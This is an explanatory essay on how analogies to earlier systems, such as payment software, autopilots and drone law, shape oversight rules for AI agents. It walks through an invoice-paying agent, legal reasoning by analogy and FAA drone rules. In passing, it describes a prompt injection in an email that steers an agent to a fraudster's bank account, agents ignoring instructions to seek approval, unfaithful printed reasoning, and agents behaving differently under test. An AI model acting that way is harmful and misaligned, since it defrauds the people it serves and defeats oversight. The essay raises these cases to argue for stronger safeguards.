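# How analogies to earlier systems shape oversight rules for AI agents

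## What is an AI agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A person might ask it to book a trip, fix a fault in a program or pay a company's bills, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. Oversight means the arrangements by which people watch, correct, stop and answer for such a system while it is in use. The people now writing oversight rules for agents have little experience with agents, so they borrow from older rules for chatbots, automated business software, aircraft autopilots, drones and self-driving cars. Those rules rest on assumptions about what the human in charge can do, and borrowing the rules means adopting those assumptions.

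### What counts as an agent

There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, for organisations that use agents. The framework instead lists features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user has set. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) cites an older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that is broad enough to include a thermostat: anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

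*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, defines them more narrowly. Its agents have a large language model (the kind of text-trained program behind modern chatbots) as their controller. They also keep information from one interaction to the next, make plans of several steps, use external tools, and can act without a person approving each step. A chatbot doesn't qualify because it lacks tools and lasting memory, and traditional automation doesn't qualify because it contains no AI. The distinction is less clear in practice, since ChatGPT can read a user's files on Google Drive once the user switches on the right tool. The same product may therefore be a chatbot or something close to an agent, depending on which tools are on.

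That example comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools that distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools. Autonomy is how far the agent can go without outside direction, which depends on how somebody has configured it. An agent that can search every file in a company but change none has a small action space and may have a good deal of autonomy. Another may be able to rewrite any file, but only with a person's approval each time. Anyone who wants to restrain an agent can therefore take away tools, require permission, or do both.

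The legal paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws a further distinction between goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, and solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The user decides what should happen, and the agent chooses the means, changes them as new information arrives, recruits other AI systems, and deals directly with outside systems to start transactions and make payments. Oversight is difficult mostly because of solution autonomy, since a person who has approved a goal has not approved any particular way of reaching it.

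### How capable and how common agents are

When Kolt wrote *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (2025), the newest agents could order groceries and reserve restaurant tables by clicking through web pages, but not reliably. Agents have improved quickly since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human tester needs. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment and have answers no program can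 check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes agents that the company's staff use for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. An agent can therefore work alone for a long time and still, more often than not, need somebody to step in. Estimated success rates also varied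 by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

Large companies have adopted agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. Of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with only about two in ten for agents.

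### One task, step by step

Suppose a company has 200 unpaid invoices from suppliers. The finance manager tells an agent to pay the ones that are due and correct, and to sort out the rest.

The language model at the agent's core first turns this goal into a plan: fetch the open invoices, match each one with an order and a delivery record, check the supplier's bank details, pay the invoices that match, query the rest, and update the ledger. A written procedure from the manager leaves the agent few choices, but if the manager has told it to use its own judgment, the agent makes the plan itself and may make a bad one. IMDA warns of plans that misread what the user wanted, and of agents that drift from their earlier plans.

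The model cannot open the accounts system by itself. It makes a tool call, which is a request in a set format that ordinary software carries out. The result comes back to the model as more text, which it uses to choose its next step. The early calls in this task only read data, so nothing outside the agent has changed yet, but a mistake at this stage can still do damage later. If the model misreads 1,480 as 14,800, the wrong figure passes into the payment, then the ledger, then the cash forecast.

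Thirty invoices match no delivery record, so the agent passes them to another agent, which has access to the company's email, to find out what arrived. Companies often build systems this way, with one supervising agent that calls on specialists as though they were tools. This has a safety advantage, because each specialist needs only the permissions for its own job. But in Feng and colleagues' terms, the supervising agent is now the email agent's user. The email agent gets its instructions from software, and the manager may never read them. Outsiders can also reach the system through email. A fraudster can send a message whose text steers the model towards a new bank account, an attack known as prompt injection.

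Finally, the agent makes changes in the world. It edits a supplier's record, orders bank transfers, writes to suppliers about disputed amounts and marks invoices as paid. Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. A clerk can correct a ledger entry in a minute, but nobody can take back an email sent to a supplier, and money that has reached a fraudster's account usually can't be recovered.

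### Where a person can come in

The manager begins to influence the agent before it starts, by choosing its tools and limits. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, exercises most of its control at this stage. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims qualify, and the maximum total of the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation, blocks whatever falls outside it and keeps a record. No one has to watch the payment being made, provided the maximum was set correctly.

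During the task, the manager could read and approve the plan, approve individual actions, follow the log, pause the agent, or take over a difficult invoice by hand. Afterwards, a reviewer can go through the record and try to correct mistakes. IMDA sorts these options into four levels of involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person may interrupt at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, it needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

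Two older terms describe many of the same arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and may intervene. The same agent can work under both arrangements, with a manager in the loop for payments above €5,000 and on the loop for smaller ones. An audit the following week fits neither term because it comes too late to prevent the payments.

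The word "cannot" in the definition of human in the loop should be taken literally. A manager can write "ask me before you pay more than €5,000" into the agent's instructions, but the agent may fail to follow them, so IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval through the surrounding system where they can. If the payment software holds every larger payment until the manager approves it, the safeguard no longer depends on the agent following instructions.

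Having a person approve every tool call would take too long. If each of the 200 invoices takes five calls, the task needs 1,000 approvals, which at half a minute each would take more than eight hours. The manager could have paid the bills personally in that time. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally that effective oversight can take so many resources that it undermines the reason for using an agent at all.

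Organisations therefore choose which parts of an agent's work people review. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's collection of cases, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This division seems sensible, but it depends on somebody sorting the requests correctly beforehand, and the agent could still make a significant error on a routine request, such as resetting a password for the wrong person.

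### What people do with the older systems

A chatbot answers in conversation, and the person decides whether to believe the answer and takes any action that follows. Conventional automated software, such as a program that sends the same rent payment every month, applies rules that people wrote in advance, and people handle the exceptions. An aircraft autopilot flies the course and altitude the pilots select, while they monitor the flight and take over when needed. A drone's remote pilot controls it from elsewhere and is legally responsible for the flight. An automated car may steer and brake while a driver watches the road, ready to take over. In a fully driverless car, nobody on board has that job, and regulators rely more on testing and certification before the car goes into service.

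The invoice agent converses like a chatbot, moves money like payment software and, like an autopilot, runs for long periods under light supervision. But the human role differs so much among these systems that the choice of comparison largely determines the finance manager's duties.

### Six assumptions about oversight

Rule-makers seldom state their assumptions about the overseer. Reed and colleagues find that regulation generally presumes people who know the risks of their activity and can control them. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar premise in the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters treated AI systems as fairly stable products that affect the world through human users. They accept that this premise may work for much conventional AI but argue that it becomes brittle with agents. Examining six assumptions separately makes it easier to see where a borrowed rule might work or fail.

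1. A person is paying attention. Approval protects the company only if the manager reads the request before clicking. The manager may have several agents running at once, as OpenAI's researchers often do, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does without enough checking.

2. That person can understand what the system is doing in time. An agent can send fifty payments while its overseer is still reading about the first. Many agents print out their reasoning, which looks like a help, but IMDA cautions that this text may not be a faithful account of why the agent acted.

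3. The person can take over or stop the system safely. If the manager halts the invoice agent after 120 payments, some suppliers have their money, some have half a correspondence, and the ledger may agree with neither. An emergency shutdown works well only if somebody foresaw what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which an irreversible action may have removed.

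4. The system stays within known limits of place and task. A payroll agent with a fixed ceiling comes close to meeting this. An agent that operates a whole computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do there. Performance in one setting may also be a poor guide to the next: Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, did much better on its second trial in the company's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

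5. An identified person or organisation answers for the system. The finance manager chose the goal, the employer is the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use), and a provider built it, perhaps on another company's model. Each knows something the others do not. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single participant in such a chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

6. The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is overseeing it. Without this, a test says little about ordinary use. A company might try the invoice agent on made-up bills before letting it near real money, but a language model responds to all the text in front of it, and a bill from "Test Supplier 1" is different text from a bill from a real firm. Its behaviour could differ between the two even if nobody designed it to.

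## How does a comparison with an earlier system become a rule?

A borrowed rule rests on an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. System S resembles system T in certain known respects, S has some further feature, and therefore T has that feature or a similar one. The premises can support this conclusion more or less strongly, but they don't make it certain. When S is an earlier system and T is an AI agent, the further feature is often a fact about the person in charge, such as that a manager can catch a mistake by reading a list.

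### Likenesses, differences and what nobody has checked

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for each system. Her table, combined with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes, sorts what people know into three groups. The positive analogy covers the known likenesses, the negative analogy covers the known differences, and the neutral analogy covers whatever is true of the old system but nobody has yet checked in the new one. An analogical argument draws its conclusion from the neutral group, because a likeness that is already confirmed needs no argument.

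Suppose the company with 200 unpaid invoices used conventional payment software before it had an agent. A clerk typed in each supplier's bank details, the program worked out amounts and dates, and the finance manager approved the list of payments before the bank sent any money. The company now wants to keep the approval rule for its agent.

| Group | Payment software | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
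| Known likeness | Pays suppliers from the company's account | Does the same |
| Known likeness | Shows a list of payments before the money goes out | Does the same |
| Known difference | Follows rules that people wrote in advance | Plans its own steps |
| Known difference | Cannot change a supplier's bank details | Can edit supplier records |
| Not yet checked | A manager who reads the list can spot a bad payment | Unknown |

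Anyone who knows the two products can fill in the first four rows. The approval rule depends on the fifth, an oversight assumption that whoever drafts the rule can easily leave out. The assumption was so plainly true of the old software that nobody needed to mention it. It is also a fact about the manager, and people comparing two machines tend to list facts about machines. For both reasons, oversight assumptions usually end up in the neutral group.

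Adding more similarities would not settle the fifth row. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* describes how Galileo saw shadows on the moon that looked and moved like the shadows of mountains on earth, and correctly inferred that the moon has mountains. An inference of the same form would put water in the moon's depressions because they look like seas, but they contain none. Norton, a philosopher, concludes that no general formula separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on particular facts someone has to find out. For the mountains, the fact was that light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on earth.

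Hesse required a causal link, in the old system, between the known likenesses and the feature that the argument carries over. She ruled out analogies where an essential part of that link was missing from the new system. As a general standard this is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also share a thirteenth, an attraction to metal points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth, but he proposed testing the guess: "Let the experiment be made." Paul Bartha later required only a clear connection of some kind in the old system, causal or not, and no critical difference that would break it in the new one. For oversight rules Hesse's stricter demand seems reasonable, because such a rule is meant to cause an outcome. The manager is supposed to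 stop bad payments by reading the list.

### Five routes into the rulebook

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an animal, a weapon, the new electricity and an "agent". Maas says the word "agent" leads policymakers to ask about incentives and whether the agent serves the person it works for. He describes five stages at which such comparisons have influence. They first affect what engineers build and investors fund, then which effects scholars study, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame their options, and finally how legislators and courts treat the technology. The routes by which a comparison becomes a rule enter this process at different stages.

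A product's name or interface can suggest a comparison at the first stage, before officials are involved. Calling a driver-assistance feature "Autopilot" encourages drivers to expect what they associate with autopilot in aircraft. An agent in a chat window looks like a chatbot, so users may assume that nothing will happen until they act on its answer. A name has no legal force by itself, but it may gain some because courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. Social media firms have resisted the label "media companies" and prefer "technology companies". Maas points out that such a label can decide which rules apply.

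Researchers tend to contribute scales of autonomy, which rank systems by how much of the task the machine does and how much it leaves to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) distinguishes inert weapons, such as a rifle; automated weapons, such as a landmine with a preset trigger; semi-autonomous weapons, which need a person either to select the target or to engage it; and autonomous weapons, which do both alone. Once a scale exists, drafters can attach a duty to each level, and drafters in another field can borrow the levels and duties together. But a level may describe a setting that the operator can change. Crootof notes that a military can switch an autonomous weapon to semi-autonomous mode. A company can change an AI agent's permissions just as easily, so a week after officials approve an agent, it may be running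 at a different level from the one they saw.

Judges and legislators can also copy a duty. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, a British case of 1932, the House of Lords held that a ginger-beer manufacturer owed reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle and who had had no chance to examine the contents beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later cases. One court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Another refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. The judges kept the duty together with the condition that justified it. That condition is close to an oversight assumption, since it concerns whether someone else could have inspected the item before the harm occurred. A company that copies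 "a manager approves every payment" from an old accounts manual copies only the duty, because the manual never stated the condition that justified it.

A legal definition may be wide enough to cover a new system without any further decision. Drones came under aviation law this way, because the legal meaning of "aircraft" already covered them. Every duty attached to the word applied at once, and nobody had to argue that a small drone resembles an airliner. This works less well when the definition is too wide or too narrow. The textbook definition of an agent that includes thermostats would be far too wide for a statute. The Outer Space Treaty was too narrow in restricting nuclear weapons "in orbit", because the Soviet Union later developed a system that could position them in space without strictly putting them in orbit.

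Finally, officials can reinterpret an old word, as American road-safety regulators did when they read "driver" to include a car's software. Such a reading can affect whether a company is liable. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that if judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If they decide that the same chatbot creates content of its own, its maker could be liable for whatever it produces, including made-up facts.

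### Do comparisons sway people without their noticing?

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor alone can change what people want done about a problem. In the best-known experiment, from *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Every student saw the same crime figures, but half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. When asked an open question about what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them most, while the great majority pointed to the figures.

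Four further experiments, with participants recruited online, helped narrow down the mechanism. Changing only one word in the opening sentence, from "beast" to "virus", still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people instead supplied a synonym for one of the two words before reading a neutral report. The metaphor also changed which issue people wanted to investigate next when it came at the start of the report, but it had no effect in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that a metaphor gives readers a structure into which they fit whatever they read afterwards. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported that the metaphor also affected choices from a ready-made list of policies.

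Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up that later version in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no such effect. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants in the final analyses. They added a neutral text that called crime "a problem", and in the first two experiments they asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading. The first three experiments were too small to exclude a slight effect of the metaphor, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one. In that experiment, 53% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement measure first, against 55% for the virus and 56% for the neutral text. Reading about crime at all moved people towards enforcement, whichever word they saw.

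In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They urged researchers to use up-to-date measures of opinion and more carefully controlled texts. The dispute is therefore open, but fairly narrow. The null results come from people ranking a list of policies, while the largest gaps come from open questions, where the first idea that comes to mind counts for more. Even in the group that read the virus metaphor in 2011, most people wanted enforcement.

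It is uncertain how far any of this applies to lawmakers, who usually work from listed options over months, while lobbyists on several sides press rival comparisons. Daniel Stone also warns in *Narrative Frames* (2026) that scholars of political metaphor use "frame" in so many senses that they sometimes attribute effects to frames that the experiments do not support. It would therefore be unwise to rest the case for caution about analogies on hidden persuasion. The legal routes have consequences even if nobody is persuaded. Once a court has put a chatbot in the same category as a search engine, for example, the chatbot's maker is protected.

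### The dispute over analogy in law

Lawyers constantly reason by analogy, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the practice's main defenders. His *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) breaks it into five steps: (1) a known case has certain characteristics; (2) a new case shares some of them; (3) the law treats the known case in a certain way; (4) some principle explains why; and (5) because the new case falls under the same principle, the law should treat it the same way. Sunstein considers the fourth step, finding the principle, the crucial and most difficult one.

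Sunstein responds to that difficulty by arguing that people can often manage with a modest principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, while still disagreeing about fundamentals. For example, a legislator who wants a human supervisor for every agent to prevent accidents can vote for the same clause as one who wants a supervisor so that victims have somebody to sue. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep society stable and let people who differ deeply show each other respect. A divided legislature probably could not regulate a new technology without them.

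If legislators agree on a clause requiring a supervisor without settling whether its purpose is to prevent accidents or to provide somebody to sue, they also leave its assumptions about oversight vague. This becomes a problem when the clause is later applied to a new kind of system. A supervisor who cannot intervene in time may still be somebody to sue, but will not prevent accidents, so nobody can say whether the borrowed clause is working without knowing which purpose the legislators had in mind.

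Some scholars doubt that analogy is a distinct kind of legal reasoning. Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, calls it a fantasy and argues that it is not among the ways people reason about law. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, think it is real but starts from a perception of similarity that depends on knowledge and training. If they are right, it may matter a good deal which ministry drafts the rules for AI agents. Officials who have spent their careers on aviation safety may compare an agent to an autopilot, while consumer-protection lawyers may compare it to a faulty product.

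Crootof makes the more specific complaint that all four analogies she considers for autonomous weapons mislead. The two common ones, weapon and combatant, lead to opposite conclusions about whether such a system can be lawful. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon is lawful as long as a commander can use it in a way that respects that distinction, but a combatant has to draw the distinction itself, which most experts in 2018 agreed no autonomous system could do. Campaigners for and against a ban switch between the two analogies as it suits them, and Crootof admits she has done so too.

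The less common analogies fail for other reasons. Child soldiers, like autonomous weapons, can act unpredictably without being criminally responsible, but the law bans their use in order to protect children, and a weapon needs no such protection. Animals are in many ways the closest match, but international law barely addresses animals in combat, so there is no rule to borrow. Crootof adds that all four comparisons suggest a single physical entity, whereas an autonomous weapon might be a network of sensors and drones, or a piece of malware.

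Crootof sometimes claims more than her conclusion needs. Every analogy has known differences, and they count against it only if they affect the reason for the rule. She shows that they do in the case of child soldiers. In effect, she carries out Sunstein's fourth step and finds that the principle does not cover the new case. She still accepts some analogies, agreeing that existing weapons law can govern many autonomous weapons already in use, and that a self-driving truck may reasonably count as a "vehicle" for speed limits and as a "driver" or "employee" when it hits somebody's car. She disagrees with Sunstein mainly about how often the principle fails to cover a new case, and she expects this to happen often with systems that choose their own means.

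### Writing rules from the system's own properties

Where no analogy fits, Crootof recommends new law to supplement the old. A new rule for AI agents might require any system that can send money to have a spending limit that its model cannot change. Because the rule doesn't refer to a pilot, driver or clerk, it doesn't rely on assumptions about what one of them could do.

Writing new rules around a technology's properties, instead of relying on an analogy, also has drawbacks. Somebody has to understand the technology well enough to pick the right properties, and early on few people do. The chosen properties may also become outdated quickly. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds that, according to Maas, treated the technology as far too static. This problem is severe for AI agents because their abilities are changing so quickly.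 Negotiating new law also takes time, particularly between countries, and until it exists the choice may be between an imperfect analogy and no rule. The lawyer Charles Dunlap, whom Crootof cites as an opponent of such new law, would rather insist on strict compliance with the existing law of war than create a special regime for each new weapon.

Avoiding explicit comparisons does not make a definition neutral. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance. A rule that defines AI by human-like performance still compares the system to a person. A new rule also lacks the years of accident reports and court cases that often show where an old one fails.

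It therefore makes sense to start with the old rule, as long as somebody checks its assumptions before relying on it and writes new provisions where those assumptions don't hold.

### A test for an analogy

The check can be short. It combines Hesse's table with her demand for a cause, and the company's approval rule shows how it works.

1. List the likenesses. The payment software and the invoice agent both pay suppliers, and both show the manager a list before any money leaves the account.

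2. Find the assumption about the overseer. The rule takes for granted that a manager who reads the list can spot a bad payment.

3. Ask what made it true in the old system. The clerk had entered the bank details, and the software could not alter them. What remained to go wrong was mostly an amount or a date, and the manager could see both on the list.

4. Check whether that cause is present in the new system. The agent can edit supplier records, and a prompt injection in an email could lead it to enter a fraudster's account number. The list would still show the right supplier and the right amount, and few managers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart.

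The borrowed rule still catches a wrong amount, but it no longer protects the company against a changed account. The company could add a second check on bank details. It could also let only the clerk edit them, not the agent, which would restore what made the old rule's assumption true and much of the rule's value. Where nobody can say what made an assumption true, the company could follow Franklin's advice by putting twenty wrong account numbers in the next trial list and counting how many the manager finds.

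## What did drone law take from crewed aviation, and what had to change?

Aviation law developed around a pilot who sits on board, can see out of the window, holds the controls and has a strong personal interest in not crashing. A drone's remote pilot has only the controls, and may barely touch them on an automated flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still started from the pilot's duties when it wrote rules for drones. Zoldi, Hyer and Switzer describe those rules as based on the model for crewed aircraft, with the remote pilot as the central actor. In 2025 the FAA proposed to do without that actor on long automated flights, and publicly explained why it wanted to change the assumptions it had borrowed from crewed aviation.

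### Is a small drone an aircraft?

In 1981, when most people knew small uncrewed aircraft as hobbyists' models, the FAA issued a short advisory circular for modellers. It asked them to stay below 400 feet, test a new model before flying it near spectators, notify an airport before flying within three miles of it, and give way to full-sized aircraft. Compliance was voluntary. The guidance suited people who flew for pleasure over open fields, and in 2007 the FAA announced that the circular did not cover anyone flying for business.

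Four years later, Raphael Pirker flew a powered foam glider around the University of Virginia to film it for a client. The FAA fined Pirker $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. It alleged that the glider had flown through a tunnel with cars in it, passed close to a heliport, and headed straight for a person on the pavement, who had to get out of the way. Pirker replied that no such regulation applied to model aircraft.

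In *Huerta v. Pirker*, an administrative law judge agreed with Pirker in March 2014. The judge reasoned that the FAA's reading of "aircraft" would extend federal flight regulations to a paper plane or a toy balsa glider. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in these cases, reversed the decision that November. The statute defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air", and the Board saw no exception for small or uncrewed ones. It sent the case back for a ruling on whether the flight had been reckless, but Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

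The Board's reading fit the text better, and the rule in dispute applied easily to drones, since a person can endanger others with an aircraft from the ground as well as from a cockpit. But the judge was right that the definition would also subject drones to rules written for larger aircraft. For instance, an aeroplane flying by visual rules during the day must carry enough fuel to reach its destination and then fly for another 30 minutes. Many battery-powered drones could not stay up for 30 minutes in total. Companies had to ask for exemptions from such rules one at a time, and the FAA still expected their pilots to hold a licence for crewed aircraft.

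### The pilot moves to the ground

Part 107, the rules that took effect in August 2016 for drones under 55 pounds, replaced most of this with duties made for drones. It kept the pilot in command, now called the "remote pilot in command", who has the final say over the flight. Under the 2015 proposal, as described in the FAA's *Small UAS NPRM Press Call*, a knowledge test would replace the private pilot's licence, and operators would inspect the drone before each flight, as pilots of crewed aircraft do.

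Other duties, such as avoiding collisions, had to change more. Pilots in a cockpit avoid other aircraft mainly by looking out, which a pilot on the ground can't do. Part 107 therefore requires the remote pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, to keep the drone in sight with no visual aid except glasses or contact lenses. Whoever is watching must be able to tell where the drone is and which way it is heading, and must also watch the sky around it. A camera on the drone is not a substitute, because it shows too little of the surrounding air.

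A second problem was that a drone is controlled over a radio link, which can fail, whereas a crewed aircraft's controls are on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the 2015 proposal listed the loss of this link and the difficulty of seeing other aircraft as two major concerns. Keeping the drone low and close to its operator limits where it can come down if the link fails.

Part 107 also forbids anyone to act as remote pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time. Crewed aviation never needed to spell this out, because a pilot can be in only one cockpit, which guaranteed each aircraft a pilot's attention. A pilot on the ground can control several drones at once, so the FAA had to write a rule to restore that guarantee.

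These duties work well for a surveyor flying one drone over one roof, but badly for a company inspecting 40 miles of power line. A small drone becomes hard to see within about half a mile, so the company would have to keep moving its pilot or post observers along the whole route, which could easily cost more than using a drone saves. Part 107 allows the FAA to waive the sight rule and the one-drone rule. Organisers of light shows, for example, have obtained waivers for one pilot to fly hundreds of drones along programmed paths. But waivers are slow to obtain and narrow in scope. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator managing 20 of them to keep its inspections running.

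Distance had already made pilots' eyesight less useful, and software was now reducing the need for manual flying too. A pilot who once had to hold a drone level against the wind could now draw a route on a screen and watch the drone follow it.

### A company in place of a pilot

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would let companies routinely fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody on the ground can see the aircraft unaided. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds loaded, for uses such as delivering packages and spraying crops.

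| | Crewed aircraft | Part 107 (2016) | Proposed Part 108 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the flight | Licensed pilot | Certificated remote pilot | The operating organisation, through a supervisor |
| How it avoids other aircraft | The pilot looks out | The pilot or an observer watches the drone and the sky | Automatic equipment and data services |
| How a person controls it | By hand or through an autopilot | By hand or along a programmed route | By simple commands to an automated system |
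| Aircraft per person | One | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | A number in the manufacturer's instructions |
| Who vouches for the machine | The FAA, with an airworthiness certificate | The remote pilot, with a check before flight | The manufacturer, by declaring that it meets accepted standards |

In a preamble quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the FAA says it wants to shift some duties "from individuals to organizations" because these drones would be "systems-controlled" rather than human-controlled. An operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" over all of a company's drones. That wording is almost unchanged from the definition of a pilot in command, but the job is different because the supervisor may not be watching any particular flight.

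The FAA expects the flight coordinator to oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need a pilot certificate, but the coordinator would need five hours' experience with the make and model within the previous 12 months. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to change the drone's speed, altitude or heading. The preamble rules out sticks, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. DroneXL points out that the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer's instructions don't call for a coordinator and the FAA accepts those instructions.

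The FAA's proposal still lets a person intervene, but by giving the drone commands rather than flying it by hand. Telling a distant drone to climb is much easier than hand-flying it, which requires judging its position from a screen, over a link that may fail at the worst moment. But a command is useful only if the coordinator notices that something is wrong, and here the proposal still relies on an old assumption about attention. It would limit staff to 14 hours on duty in a day and 50 in a week, with ten hours' continuous rest before each shift. These limits reduce fatigue, but they don't establish how many drones a rested person can follow.

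Pilot Institute explains that under the FAA's draft rule, manufacturers would publish the ratio of drones to coordinators in their operating instructions, and the FAA would review case by case any proposal to fly several drones. A company's permit would also cap its fleet at 100 aircraft for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveying and ten for agriculture. These caps don't set the number of coordinators, so a delivery firm with 100 drones could have one or twenty. The manufacturer probably knows most about how often its drones need help, but it also has a commercial reason to promise a high ratio. In Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, some experts say the draft's distinctions about supervision are sometimes inconsistent. Setting a safe ratio would require measuring how well people supervise several drones during faults, and the same problem arises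 when one person supervises many AI agents.

Moving responsibility to the organisation seems sensible, since a coordinator with five hours' experience can't repair bad software or hire more staff. DroneXL raised concerns about how far the FAA would rely on companies to check themselves, and recalled the trouble at the aircraft maker Boeing, where the agency had left much of the safety certification work to the company's own employees. How well the approach works would depend largely on how often inspectors visit and what they can see. The FAA does plan closer review of larger operations, which would need a certificate instead of a permit and would have to have a formal safety management system.

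### What replaces the pilot's eyes

To avoid collisions under Part 108, a drone operator would share the flight's "operational intent", a block of airspace with a start and end time, before takeoff. A data service would compare this with the plans of other drones and resolve any overlap. In flight, software would check that the drone stayed inside its block. Detect-and-avoid equipment would receive position signals from nearby crewed aircraft and automatically steer the drone clear of them.

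This works only with aircraft that send a signal. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, but the United States requires it only in busier airspace. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting too, but only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Obstacles such as cranes also send no signal. AOPA reported that two of Amazon's newest delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025, about two miles from the company's distribution centre.

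Elsewhere, the FAA proposed to deal with aircraft that don't broadcast their position by changing who gives way. Drones now yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would have right of way unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in Class B or C airspace, or flying over one of the most crowded areas. An old biplane crossing open country without a transmitter would have to yield to a delivery drone.

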